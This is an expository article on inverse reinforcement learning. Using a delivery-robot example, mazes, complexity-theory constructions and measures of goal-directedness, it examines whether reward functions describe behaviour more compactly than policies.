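# Reward functions as compact descriptions of behaviour, and the case for inverse reinforcement learning

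## What are rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward, which is a numerical score for its performance, and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. In IRL, the reward is unknown and must be inferred from observed behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem in the late 1990s, drawn by the idea that a reward could describe behaviour compactly. A skilled driver, for example, makes thousands of small decisions in an hour, but most of them may follow from a short statement of what counts as driving well. If so, a machine that has this statement may be better placed to drive well than one that has only a record of the decisions.

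### One robot, five rooms

Nearly everyone in the field models acting over time as a Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to the work of Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960. Its parts are easiest to see in a small example. A delivery robot is in a building's mailroom with a parcel for an office across the floor. It can go straight through the lobby, where visitors stand about, or go around by the north and then the east corridor, which takes one more move.

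The *states* of this MDP are the five rooms. A state must describe the situation fully enough that knowing more about the past wouldn't help predict what comes next. If a low battery slowed the robot down, for instance, the charge would have to be part of the state. The *actions* are moves through a door into a neighbouring room. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. For example, if the lobby door sticks one time in ten, pushing it from the mailroom takes the robot to the lobby with probability 0.9 and leaves it in the mailroom with probability 0.1. To keep the calculations short, we assume that every door always opens.

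The *reward function* assigns a number to each state. Here the office gets 10 and ends the run, the lobby gets −2 because a robot there is a nuisance to visitors, and the other rooms get 0. Rewards can also attach to a state and an action together, or to a transition from one state to the next. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists all three forms. The last part is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery one step later is worth a tenth less.

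A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It has to cover the lobby even for a robot that never goes there. The *value function* of a policy π gives the total future reward to expect from each state if the robot follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the reward function, and E is the average over any randomness in the dynamics and the policy. The value of the mailroom is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3 for a policy that goes through the lobby, and 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 for a policy that takes the corridors. The longer route is therefore better, and the *optimal policy* takes it. This is the policy whose value from every state is at least as high as any other policy's.

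Adding up whole routes becomes hopeless in a building of any size. Bellman's equation gets round this by tying the best achievable value of each state, written V*, to the values of its neighbours:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

The value of a room is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best room to go to next. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can approach it from any starting guess by applying the right-hand side again and again, since each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by the discount factor at most. The optimal policy then takes, in each room, the move that attains the maximum. For the robot the solution is this:

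| Room | Reward | Value under the optimal policy | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailroom | 0 | 7.29 | north corridor |
| North corridor | 0 | 8.1 | east corridor |
| East corridor | 0 | 9 | office |
| Lobby | −2 | 7 | office |
| Office | 10 | 10 | (the run ends) |

Reward and value are easy to mix up. The north corridor has a reward of 0, because nothing good happens there, but a high value, because it is on the way to the office.

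### From reward to behaviour, and back

The forward problem is to derive a policy from a reward function. Any procedure that does this, even a flawed one, is a *planner*. Solving Bellman's equation directly is one way to plan. Reinforcement learning is another, and it also works when the dynamics are unknown, because the agent learns from samples of its actions, the rewards that followed and the resulting states.

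Someone has to specify the reward. For chess this takes one line: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Most tasks are harder to specify. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into a crowded motorway. A designer might start with +1 for any action that narrows the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic, and −1 for any action that widens it. But a good merge also depends on the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds a term for distance and must then decide how much a metre is worth in units of speed. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, describes the same problem for city driving, where the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more pedestrians count than stop signs. Good drivers make these trade-offs routinely without being able to state the numbers.

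In Arora and Doshi's definition, an IRL method takes in an MDP without its reward function (the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor) and evidence about a *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose behaviour the method is to explain. This evidence may be the demonstrator's complete policy, but more often it is a set of trajectories, which are records of the states the demonstrator passed through and the action taken in each. The method must return a reward function that best explains the evidence.

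"Best explains" has no meaning until somebody says how rewards give rise to behaviour. The simplest assumption, and the original one, is that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy. A method also needs some limit on the reward functions it will consider, and a common choice is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

The features φ are quantities that the designer knows how to measure, such as speed or distance to the next car. The weights w are unknown, and IRL in this form is a search for their values. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an example in which an expert supplies routes through a city and the learner looks for the parameters of a reward function that best account for those routes.

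Suppose an observer of the delivery robot knows the floor plan, the discount factor, and that the reward consists of 10 for a delivery and an unknown penalty c for entering the lobby. The observer sees the robot take the corridors every time. If the robot is acting optimally, the corridor route, worth 7.29, must be at least as good as the lobby route, worth 8.1 − 0.9c, so c is at least 0.9. The true penalty is 2, but the robot would behave the same way if it were 1 or 20. Most IRL problems leave the reward undetermined in a similar way, often by far more than one number.

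### Where the idea came from

Inferring goals from behaviour is older than AI. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference, in which a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function, and Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control to this work. In the 1980s econometricians, including Rust, extended the inference of preferences to sequences of choices under uncertainty, using an MDP to model the person choosing.

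The problem entered AI through *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. This requires measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical surroundings, including its own body.

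One of Russell's reasons for proposing inverse reinforcement learning was scientific. Psychologists and biologists were using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, but such models need a reward function, which nobody can observe, so modellers had to assume one. Bee foraging was the usual example. A model might assume that the reward at each flower depends only on its nectar, but a real bee may also weigh flight time and the risk from wind and predators. Modellers can't work out in advance how much nectar would make up for an extra minute of flight. Russell proposed treating the reward function as unknown and estimating it from where the bees actually go.

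The motorway merge involves the same kind of trade-offs, which is why the method also appealed to engineers. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first full mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They suggested using the result to find the reward function that a natural system is optimising, as Russell had proposed, and for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who already has it.

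### Copying the behaviour or learning the reward

A machine can learn from demonstrations without a reward function by copying the demonstrator. *Behavioural cloning* uses recorded pairs of states and actions to train a model to predict the action from the state, much as one trains a model to name the animal in a photograph. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the early example of ALVINN, a neural network from 1988 that learned to steer a vehicle by imitating a human driver. Cloning is the long-standing alternative to IRL and requires less. It needs no model of the dynamics and, as Rawat and Rust point out, no assumption that the demonstrator's actions are optimal. With enough examples, the model learns what the demonstrator does.

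Ng and Russell argue for learning the reward function rather than the policy because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a sentence that later writers, including The Gradient, often quote. They present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole, without proving it. Elsewhere in the same paper they are more guarded, saying that the reward function "often" gives a "much more parsimonious description of behavior", in the words that Rawat and Rust cite.

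*Succinct* refers to length. The robot's reward function has two numbers, one for the office and one for the lobby, and would still have only two in a building of a thousand rooms, where a policy needs an entry for every room. (It is harder than this example suggests to say in what sense rewards really are shorter.) *Robust* and *transferable* concern what happens when circumstances change. Suppose the caretaker locks the north corridor. A robot that has cloned the old behaviour will still turn north from the mailroom and push at the locked door. If the robot instead has the reward function and the new floor plan, it can plan again. The corridor route is gone but the lobby route is still worth 6.3, so it goes through the lobby. Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell the point that even a little more noise in the dynamics can spoil a learned policy, while the reward function stays the same.

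Economists make a similar distinction between models that summarise how people have behaved and models that infer the preferences behind that behaviour. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with the Danish car market. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so historical data provide little evidence of what buyers would do if the tax fell. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute what buyers would do under other rates.

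The idea behind Ng and Russell's sentence still motivates the field. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens with it, then examines when a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, with a reward, which can transfer "in principle".

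The claim has led to two hopes. The nearer-term one is that robots, cars and programs could learn a skill from a modest number of demonstrations and still perform well in situations no demonstrator has faced. The other is that machines could learn what people value. Nobody has managed to write human values down as a reward function, and the motorway merge example suggests that an attempt would go badly. But people act on their values all the time, and Russell has since argued that a machine could learn those values by observing them. The demonstrator is then a person going about ordinary life, and the unknown reward function represents what that person cares about.

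## In what sense is a reward function shorter than the behaviour it produces?

### Counting bits in a maze

Suppose a robot has to reach one cell of a 10 by 10 maze and can move north, south, east or west. The simplest way to store a policy is a table with one move for each cell. A choice among four moves takes two bits, so the table takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. The reward function is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so storing it only requires specifying one cell in a hundred, which takes about 7 bits. If the robot has to reach the same cell in ten mazes with different walls, it needs ten tables, or 2,000 bits, while the reward function still takes about 7 bits.

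Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested an early IRL method on a larger grid of the same kind. It had 128 × 128 cells, so its policy table takes 32,768 bits. The reward depended only on which of 64 square blocks the robot was in, and on average nine blocks in ten had zero reward. Marking the blocks with nonzero reward takes 64 bits, and giving each of the six or so a 16-bit weight takes about a hundred more. Abbeel and Ng also point to biology, where short reward functions written by hand often account for complicated behaviour. One example is Neville Hogan's 1984 minimum-jerk principle, which says that primates move their limbs so as to keep changes in acceleration small. This one criterion replaces a separate description of the hand's path in every reach.

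These counts leave out a map of the walls and a way of finding routes on it, which in MDP terms are the dynamics and the planner. Nobody can get from a goal cell to a move without both. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 places where a wall can stand between two neighbouring cells, so a map takes up to 180 bits. Goal and map together take up to 187 bits, hardly less than the table's 200. The totals are close because most of the table's length encodes the map. In a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, the arrows in the policy table run along every open passage, so anyone could redraw the walls from them.

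The planner adds perhaps 3,000 bits if it is a route search of about fifteen lines of ordinary code. That is more than all ten tables take, but the same search works in every maze. For a hundred mazes, the tables take 20,000 bits, while the goal and the search still take about 3,000, provided that the robot gets its maps from somewhere else. Robots often have maps already. A delivery robot, for example, has a floor plan for other reasons, and it can use the same search for every errand. A table has no entry for a new cell, but Arora and Doshi write that a reward function remains a useful starting point for an agent whose surroundings include some states that the demonstrator's lacked.

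The number of bits matters to a learner because it measures how many possibilities there are to choose from. One maze has 2²⁰⁰ possible tables, and each move the learner sees fills in one entry, so a learner with no other assumptions has to see the demonstrator in all hundred cells. There are only a hundred possible goals, and a few routes may be enough to identify the right one. Abbeel and Ng prove a similar guarantee for their method. The number of demonstrations that suffices to nearly match the expert grows with the number of reward features and doesn't depend on the number of states. Ge, in lecture slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reasoning that the reward is "often fairly succinct", the policy is "typically very complex", and behavioural cloning assumes "policy simplicity".

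### With unlimited computing time, neither is shorter

A policy can be written as a program instead of a table. A program that finds the shortest route to cell 57 and takes the first step is a policy, because it gives a move in every cell, and it is at most as long as the descriptions of the goal and the search combined. A fair comparison has to be between the shortest description of the reward and the shortest description of the policy.

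The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, however long the program takes to run. Write K(x | D) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has the dynamics D (and the discount factor) to work with. Now take any reward function R. Somebody can write, once and for all, a planner that accepts any finite MDP, solves Bellman's equation and prints the best action in each state, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Call its length c₁. Joining this planner to the shortest program for R makes a program for the policy π that the planner returns, so

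$$K(\pi \mid D) \;\le\; K(R \mid D) + c_1$$

The shortest description of the policy is therefore at most a constant longer than that of the reward. The constant is the same whether the maze has a hundred cells or a billion.

To go the other way, start from any policy π and define a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

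An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, which is the most that any agent can collect, and every departure from π loses something. So π is the only optimal policy for this reward, whatever the dynamics. Turning a program for π into a program for R_π takes one comparison, which adds a constant length c₂. Hence

$$\min_{R} K(R \mid D) \;\le\; K(\pi \mid D) + c_2$$

where the minimum runs over all reward functions from which the planner returns π. (The restriction matters. Every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, and that reward would otherwise be the shortest in every case.)

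Together, the two inequalities mean that the lengths of the shortest suitable reward and the shortest program for the policy differ by at most a constant. If a reward takes 7 bits, the behaviour it produces can be described in 7 bits plus the length of the planner. If a behaviour takes at least a million bits to describe, so does any reward that produces it, to within the constant.

The reward for copying the policy comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), who use it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* as a step towards a theorem about inferring what people want. They pair it with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead. Looking ahead would not help here, because the reward function already contains the whole policy and the planner only has to read it out.

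For a single maze, R_π consists of the same 200 bits of arrows, and if a wall moves, it rewards the robot for walking into the new wall. It is therefore fair to object that R_π is a reward function in name only, but this also weakens the original claim, because being a reward function doesn't by itself make a description short or portable. The 7-bit reward is portable because it leaves out the map.

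The saving in data comes from searching fewer policies, which a learner can do without rewards. A learner that searched directly among the hundred policies of the form "take the shortest route to cell g" would need no more demonstrations than one that inferred the goal. IRL contributes a principled way of picking a small set of policies out of 2²⁰⁰, namely those that are optimal for some simple reward.

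How much the constants matter depends on the size of the problem and on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the length of a description can differ between two languages by an arbitrarily large constant, and that one could design a language in which any chosen object has a one-symbol name. For a 200-bit maze, the constants dominate. The equal-length result is informative only for behaviour whose description is long compared with that of a planner.

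### Where the advantage survives

The result also depends on setting no limit on how long programs can run. Like the reward for chess, a program for perfect play is short, because it only has to search every continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. But no computer could ever finish that search. A player needs a policy that gives a move within minutes, and nobody knows a short description of a perfect policy that fast. So the useful comparison is between descriptions that a machine can use quickly.

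Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in a world whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. The example is easiest to follow in binary. Action 0 deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest left one place. Action 1 does the same and then, ignoring carries, flips the digit in place H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent under the discount factor γ. The reward is 1 when the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty if the agent takes action 1. An action therefore determines whether the agent is rewarded H steps later, when the digit in place H reaches the front. The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

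The graph of each action's dynamics consists of at most three straight lines, but the optimal policy jumps between 0 and 1 so often that it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. That is 2,048 pieces for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 0.99. Dong and colleagues prove that a policy made of straight pieces needs exponentially many of them even to earn 92% of the best possible reward, and that a neural network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide. An agent can avoid representing all these pieces by planning. If it looks k steps ahead before it consults an approximate value function, its behaviour can have 2ᵏ times as many pieces as that function.

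And yet the policy took only a few words to state above: look at digit H + 1. It is exponentially long as a list of straight lines and very short in binary notation. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that counting linear pieces isn't a fundamental measure, and use Boolean circuits instead, which can represent any function that a computer stores. (Russell is the same Stuart Russell who brought IRL into AI.)

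A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes bits as input and outputs bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates in a layer work at once, depth corresponds to time. The class *AC0* contains the functions that circuits of constant depth and size polynomial in the number of input bits can compute, where each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Roughly, AC0 contains the functions that a reasonable amount of hardware can compute in a fixed number of parallel steps.

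Checking whether all n bits are 0 is in AC0, since a circuit can invert each bit with a NOT gate and feed the results into one AND gate. Parity, the problem of determining whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is not in AC0. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a circuit with just one layer of ANDs feeding an OR needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd patterns. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity circuits with a constant number of layers cannot have polynomial size.

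Zhu and colleagues build an MDP around this fact. In their *parity MDP*, the state is a string of n bits, each action names two positions and flips the bits there, and the reward is 1 when every bit is 0. The single AND gate just described computes the reward. The dynamics are also simple, because each new bit depends only on the old bit and whether the action named its position. But every move changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it the same, so the agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one move but can never reach it from 0111. The optimal value of a state is therefore positive if the number of 1s is even and zero if it is odd. No small, shallow circuit can compute this value function, because adding one OR gate would turn it into a small, shallow circuit for parity, which does not exist.

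This separates the reward from the value function but not from the policy, and the usual claim requires both. Abbeel and Ng describe the reward as more succinct than "the policy or the value function", but the parity MDP has an easy policy: flip any two 1s, and if there are none, name the same position twice so that nothing changes. If a single 1 is left over, the agent can't succeed and every action is equally good. A small circuit of constant depth can find the first two 1s in a string, so this policy is in AC0, as is the reward.

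The same is true of majority MDPs, the wider family that Zhu and colleagues study next. In these MDPs, a counter steps through the bits of a string. At each step the agent either flips the current bit or moves on, and it gets a reward for reaching a target pattern. The value depends on how many bits are still wrong, which AC0 circuits can't count. The policy only has to compare the current bit with the target, and Zhu and colleagues write it out in one line of their proof.

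### Measurements in simulated robots

Bit strings built to be difficult may tell us little about real tasks, so Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test control methods. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on each of five standard tasks (an ant, a hopper, a half-cheetah, a walker and a pole balancing on a cart) and recorded its trajectories. They then trained small neural networks, all with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the reward or the optimal value of an action, and compared the errors after scaling each by the typical size of the quantity. Over five runs per task, the error was much larger for the value function than for the reward or the dynamics in every task. The order stayed the same for networks of one to three layers and 16 to 128 units, and when they estimated the values in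 two other ways.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the measurement and also measured the policy, which makes their result more relevant to IRL. They used four tasks (ant, half-cheetah, pole and humanoid), networks with two or three layers of 16 or 32 units, and between 30,000 and 300,000 recorded steps. In every configuration, the value function was the hardest to fit, followed by the policy, and the reward and the dynamics were the easiest.

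There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, people wrote the rewards in these tasks by hand, usually as a short formula such as forward speed minus a penalty for effort. For the balancing pole, the reward is 1 for each moment that the pole stays up. A small network can be expected to learn a formula short enough for somebody to write down, but the reward behind a person's driving may not be as short. Second, the "optimal policy" was the output of a trained network with layers of 256 units, and some of its irregularities may be accidents of training that a good policy for the task wouldn't need. The experiments are good evidence that in common benchmarks a learned policy is harder to compress than the reward it was trained on. They are weaker evidence about the tasks for which people want IRL, where nobody has managed to write a reward.

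### A policy that is hard to compute

Feng and Zhong also object to the majority MDPs because a neural network with a few layers and a polynomial number of units can represent the value function in them. Unlike AC0 circuits, neural networks can count, because each unit adds up its inputs. A gap that matters for modern systems therefore has to involve something harder than counting.

They find it in *3-SAT*, a problem in logic. The input is a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause at once. Finding such a choice may be hard, since a hundred variables allow about 10³⁰ choices. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that proposed solutions are quick to check and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick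 to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In the *3-SAT MDP*, the state contains a formula with n clauses, the current true-or-false setting of its n variables, and a step counter. At the first step the agent may give up, in which case it receives 0.5 at the end. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 if the final setting satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Feng and Zhong compare this to a car that must decide at the start whether its destination is reachable.

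In Feng and Zhong's construction, an agent is given a 3-SAT formula and can either give up or set the variables one at a time. Computing the reward only requires substituting the values into the formula and checking the clauses, which a small circuit of constant depth can do. The dynamics only involve writing one bit and advancing a counter. But the best first move is to try if the formula has a solution and give up if it doesn't, so a method for computing the optimal policy would also solve 3-SAT. Feng and Zhong conclude that computing the policy and computing the value function are both NP-complete. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent either, although such a network can represent the reward and the dynamics. The same construction works for any other NP-complete problem, and for a version in which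 the agent's attempts to set a variable go wrong a third of the time.

In the 3-SAT MDP, the reward is simpler than the policy. This is consistent with the equal-length result because the optimal policy also has a short program, which tries every setting of the variables and gives up if none works, but takes exponentially long to run. The policy is long only if it must be written in a form that gives answers quickly.

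For the same reason, the advantage is less useful than it may look. An agent with the reward and the dynamics of the 3-SAT MDP has a compact description of the task, but it still has to solve 3-SAT to plan. Feng and Zhong treat this as a separate kind of error, due to optimisation rather than representation. The separation is reasonable if the question is what a learner should try to learn. But a short reward can be easy to learn and take little memory to store, yet be very hard to act on because planning takes so long.

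### Policies as simple as the reward, or simpler

Feng and Zhong also construct an MDP in which the reward has no advantage over the policy. The state contains a Boolean circuit of n gates, most of whose values are still unknown. An action picks a gate and computes its value if its inputs are known, and the agent receives 1 whenever the value of the output gate is 1. A good policy is to pick the lowest-numbered gate that is ready and not yet done. This policy is in AC0, as are the reward and the dynamics. Only the value function is hard, because the value of the starting state depends on what the circuit will eventually output. Computing that output is *P-complete*. A computer can do it in polynomial time, but researchers widely believe that no amount of parallel hardware would make it fast. Similarly, someone with a long list of tasks can often do the next one that is ready without being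 able to predict whether the project will succeed.

When the number of actions is moderate, the policy can't be much more complex than the value function. Given the value of each action, an agent only has to pick the highest, and Feng and Zhong prove that this step adds little complexity. There is no such guarantee that the reward and the dynamics are simpler than the policy. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that the policy is simpler if the dynamics are complicated and the reward is zero everywhere, since any policy is then optimal, but they suggest that such cases may be pathological. A milder version is common. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state can be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. For example, a delivery robot may pass a window onto a busy street. A full model of the dynamics would include the traffic, but the policy can ignore it.

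Even value functions aren't always hard to compute. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that deep networks can solve these equations without the "curse of dimensionality", in which the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The parity and 3-SAT constructions show that large gaps exist, but not how often they occur in tasks of practical interest.

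A reward function can also be longer than the behaviour it produces. Suppose a robot walks through 1,000 rooms in a row, each with a left door and a right door that both lead to the next room. The right door gives a different reward in each room, with no pattern across rooms, and each of these rewards takes 20 bits to write down. The left door always gives one unit less. The reward function then takes 20,000 bits, while the optimal policy is simply "always go right".

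This doesn't contradict the equal-length result, because a much shorter reward produces the same behaviour. It gives 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so it simply rewards copying the policy. A learner that watched the robot and looked for the simplest explanation would settle on this reward, and would predict the robot's choices perfectly without learning the value of any room. If somebody then let the robot skip rooms, the short reward wouldn't show which ones to skip. The true reward is longer because it contains information that the behaviour never revealed.

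### What compactness depends on

It is now possible to state the claim precisely. Suppose that an agent has to pursue one reward function R in N environments with dynamics D₁ to D_N, and write ℓ for description length. To act from the reward, the agent needs R, a planner P and the dynamics. To act from stored behaviour, it needs the policies π₁ to π_N in a form that yields each decision within some time limit t. The reward is the shorter starting point if

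$$\ell(R) + \ell(P) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(D_i) \;<\; \ell_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$$

where ℓₜ counts only descriptions that meet the time limit.

If the planner can finish within the limit t, then R, P and the dynamics are themselves a fast description of the policies, so they can be shorter than the shortest fast description by at most a constant. A large gap requires a planner that may take longer than t, as in the 3-SAT MDP, or a restriction on how the agent stores its behaviour, such as in a table or a small network. If the agent already has the planner and the dynamics, their terms drop out of the left-hand side, leaving only the length of R, which is 7 bits in the maze and 20,000 bits in the rooms with two doors.

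## When does a reward function explain behaviour, and when does it merely fit it?

A learner that searches for a reward behind some behaviour will always find one, because every policy is optimal under a reward for copying that policy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this that covers beliefs as well as goals. For any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, there is an imagined environment, with a goal in it, for which the system's behaviour is the best possible. The environment and goal may be trivial, for example if success never depends on what the system does. A reward function must therefore do more than fit behaviour to explain it. One proposal is that it must make the behaviour shorter to describe.

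### Describing a path with and without a goal

The proposal builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can take the *physical stance*, working from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, or the *intentional stance*, treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett thought the intentional stance was worth taking whenever it helps with prediction.

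*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing program such as AlphaGo's policy network, the mechanical description is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

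To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* description is a rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever is in the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which makes about 10¹⁴ rules. An *agent* description names one balloon as the goal, gives a reward of 1 for reaching it, and assumes that the triangle makes the best move except for occasional errors. Each side averages the probability of the observed moves over all its rules or goals, so neither can pick a favourite afterwards. If M_d and M_g are the two averages and the observer starts out undecided, then

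$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

This is also a comparison of lengths, since the best code for an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose the triangle makes 15 moves towards a balloon, each the only best move. A plain list of the moves takes 30 bits. The agent description takes 6 bits, 2 to name the balloon and 4 because the error rate is unknown (averaged over all error rates, the probability of 15 correct moves in a row is 1/16). In a device description, the first move in each new situation takes 2 bits, and repeating it in the same situation takes fewer each time. After nine repetitions, the next takes about 0.4 bits. Device descriptions are therefore short when the triangle keeps meeting the same few situations and reacts to each one the same way every time.

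Orseau and colleagues report their results in natural logarithms. In bits, they are as follows:

| What the triangle does | Length as a device | Length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

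For the straight run, the goal saves 9.9 bits, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1. For the circles, the goal makes the description longer, because a plain list of 25 moves takes only 50 bits. For the random walk, neither description is shorter than the list of moves, which takes 200 bits.

The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to another. Describing this path takes 93.0 bits as a device and 132.9 as an agent with a single goal, but only 43.7 as an agent that may change its goal. Similarly, the four goals considered do not include avoiding walls, which someone might say is what the wall-follower wants. These counts also leave out the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, any agent can be rewritten as a device whose description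 is longer only by the fixed length of an interpreter. This is the same as the equal-length result for rewards and policies. They suggest penalising computing time as well as length.

### What the system would have done

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that some behaviour is too short to compress. A system that makes one yes-or-no choice can behave in only two ways, so one bit is enough to record what it did. They also object that the test covers only what the system actually did. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

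This matters for IRL because a delivery robot that has cloned the corridor route and one that plans it from a reward produce identical trajectories until the caretaker locks the north corridor. Any test based on the earlier trajectories must therefore give both robots the same score.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is trying to get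 the cheese will switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

This definition handles a single binary choice and excludes the rock. It also excludes a thermostat on its own, which would behave the same way if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. A thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Applying the definition requires experiments, which are easy to run in a simulator but missing from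 most records of human behaviour.

### A scale for goal-directedness

Both of these approaches sort systems into agents and everything else. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a reward function predicts a policy compared with guessing at random. They do not assume that the system is competent. For each level of expected reward, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since this policy adds the fewest further assumptions. In an MDP, these policies are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. A number β sets how strongly they favour the better actions. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the score of the best-predicting β:

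$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π_β is the Boltzmann-rational policy for reward R, and |A| is the number of actions.

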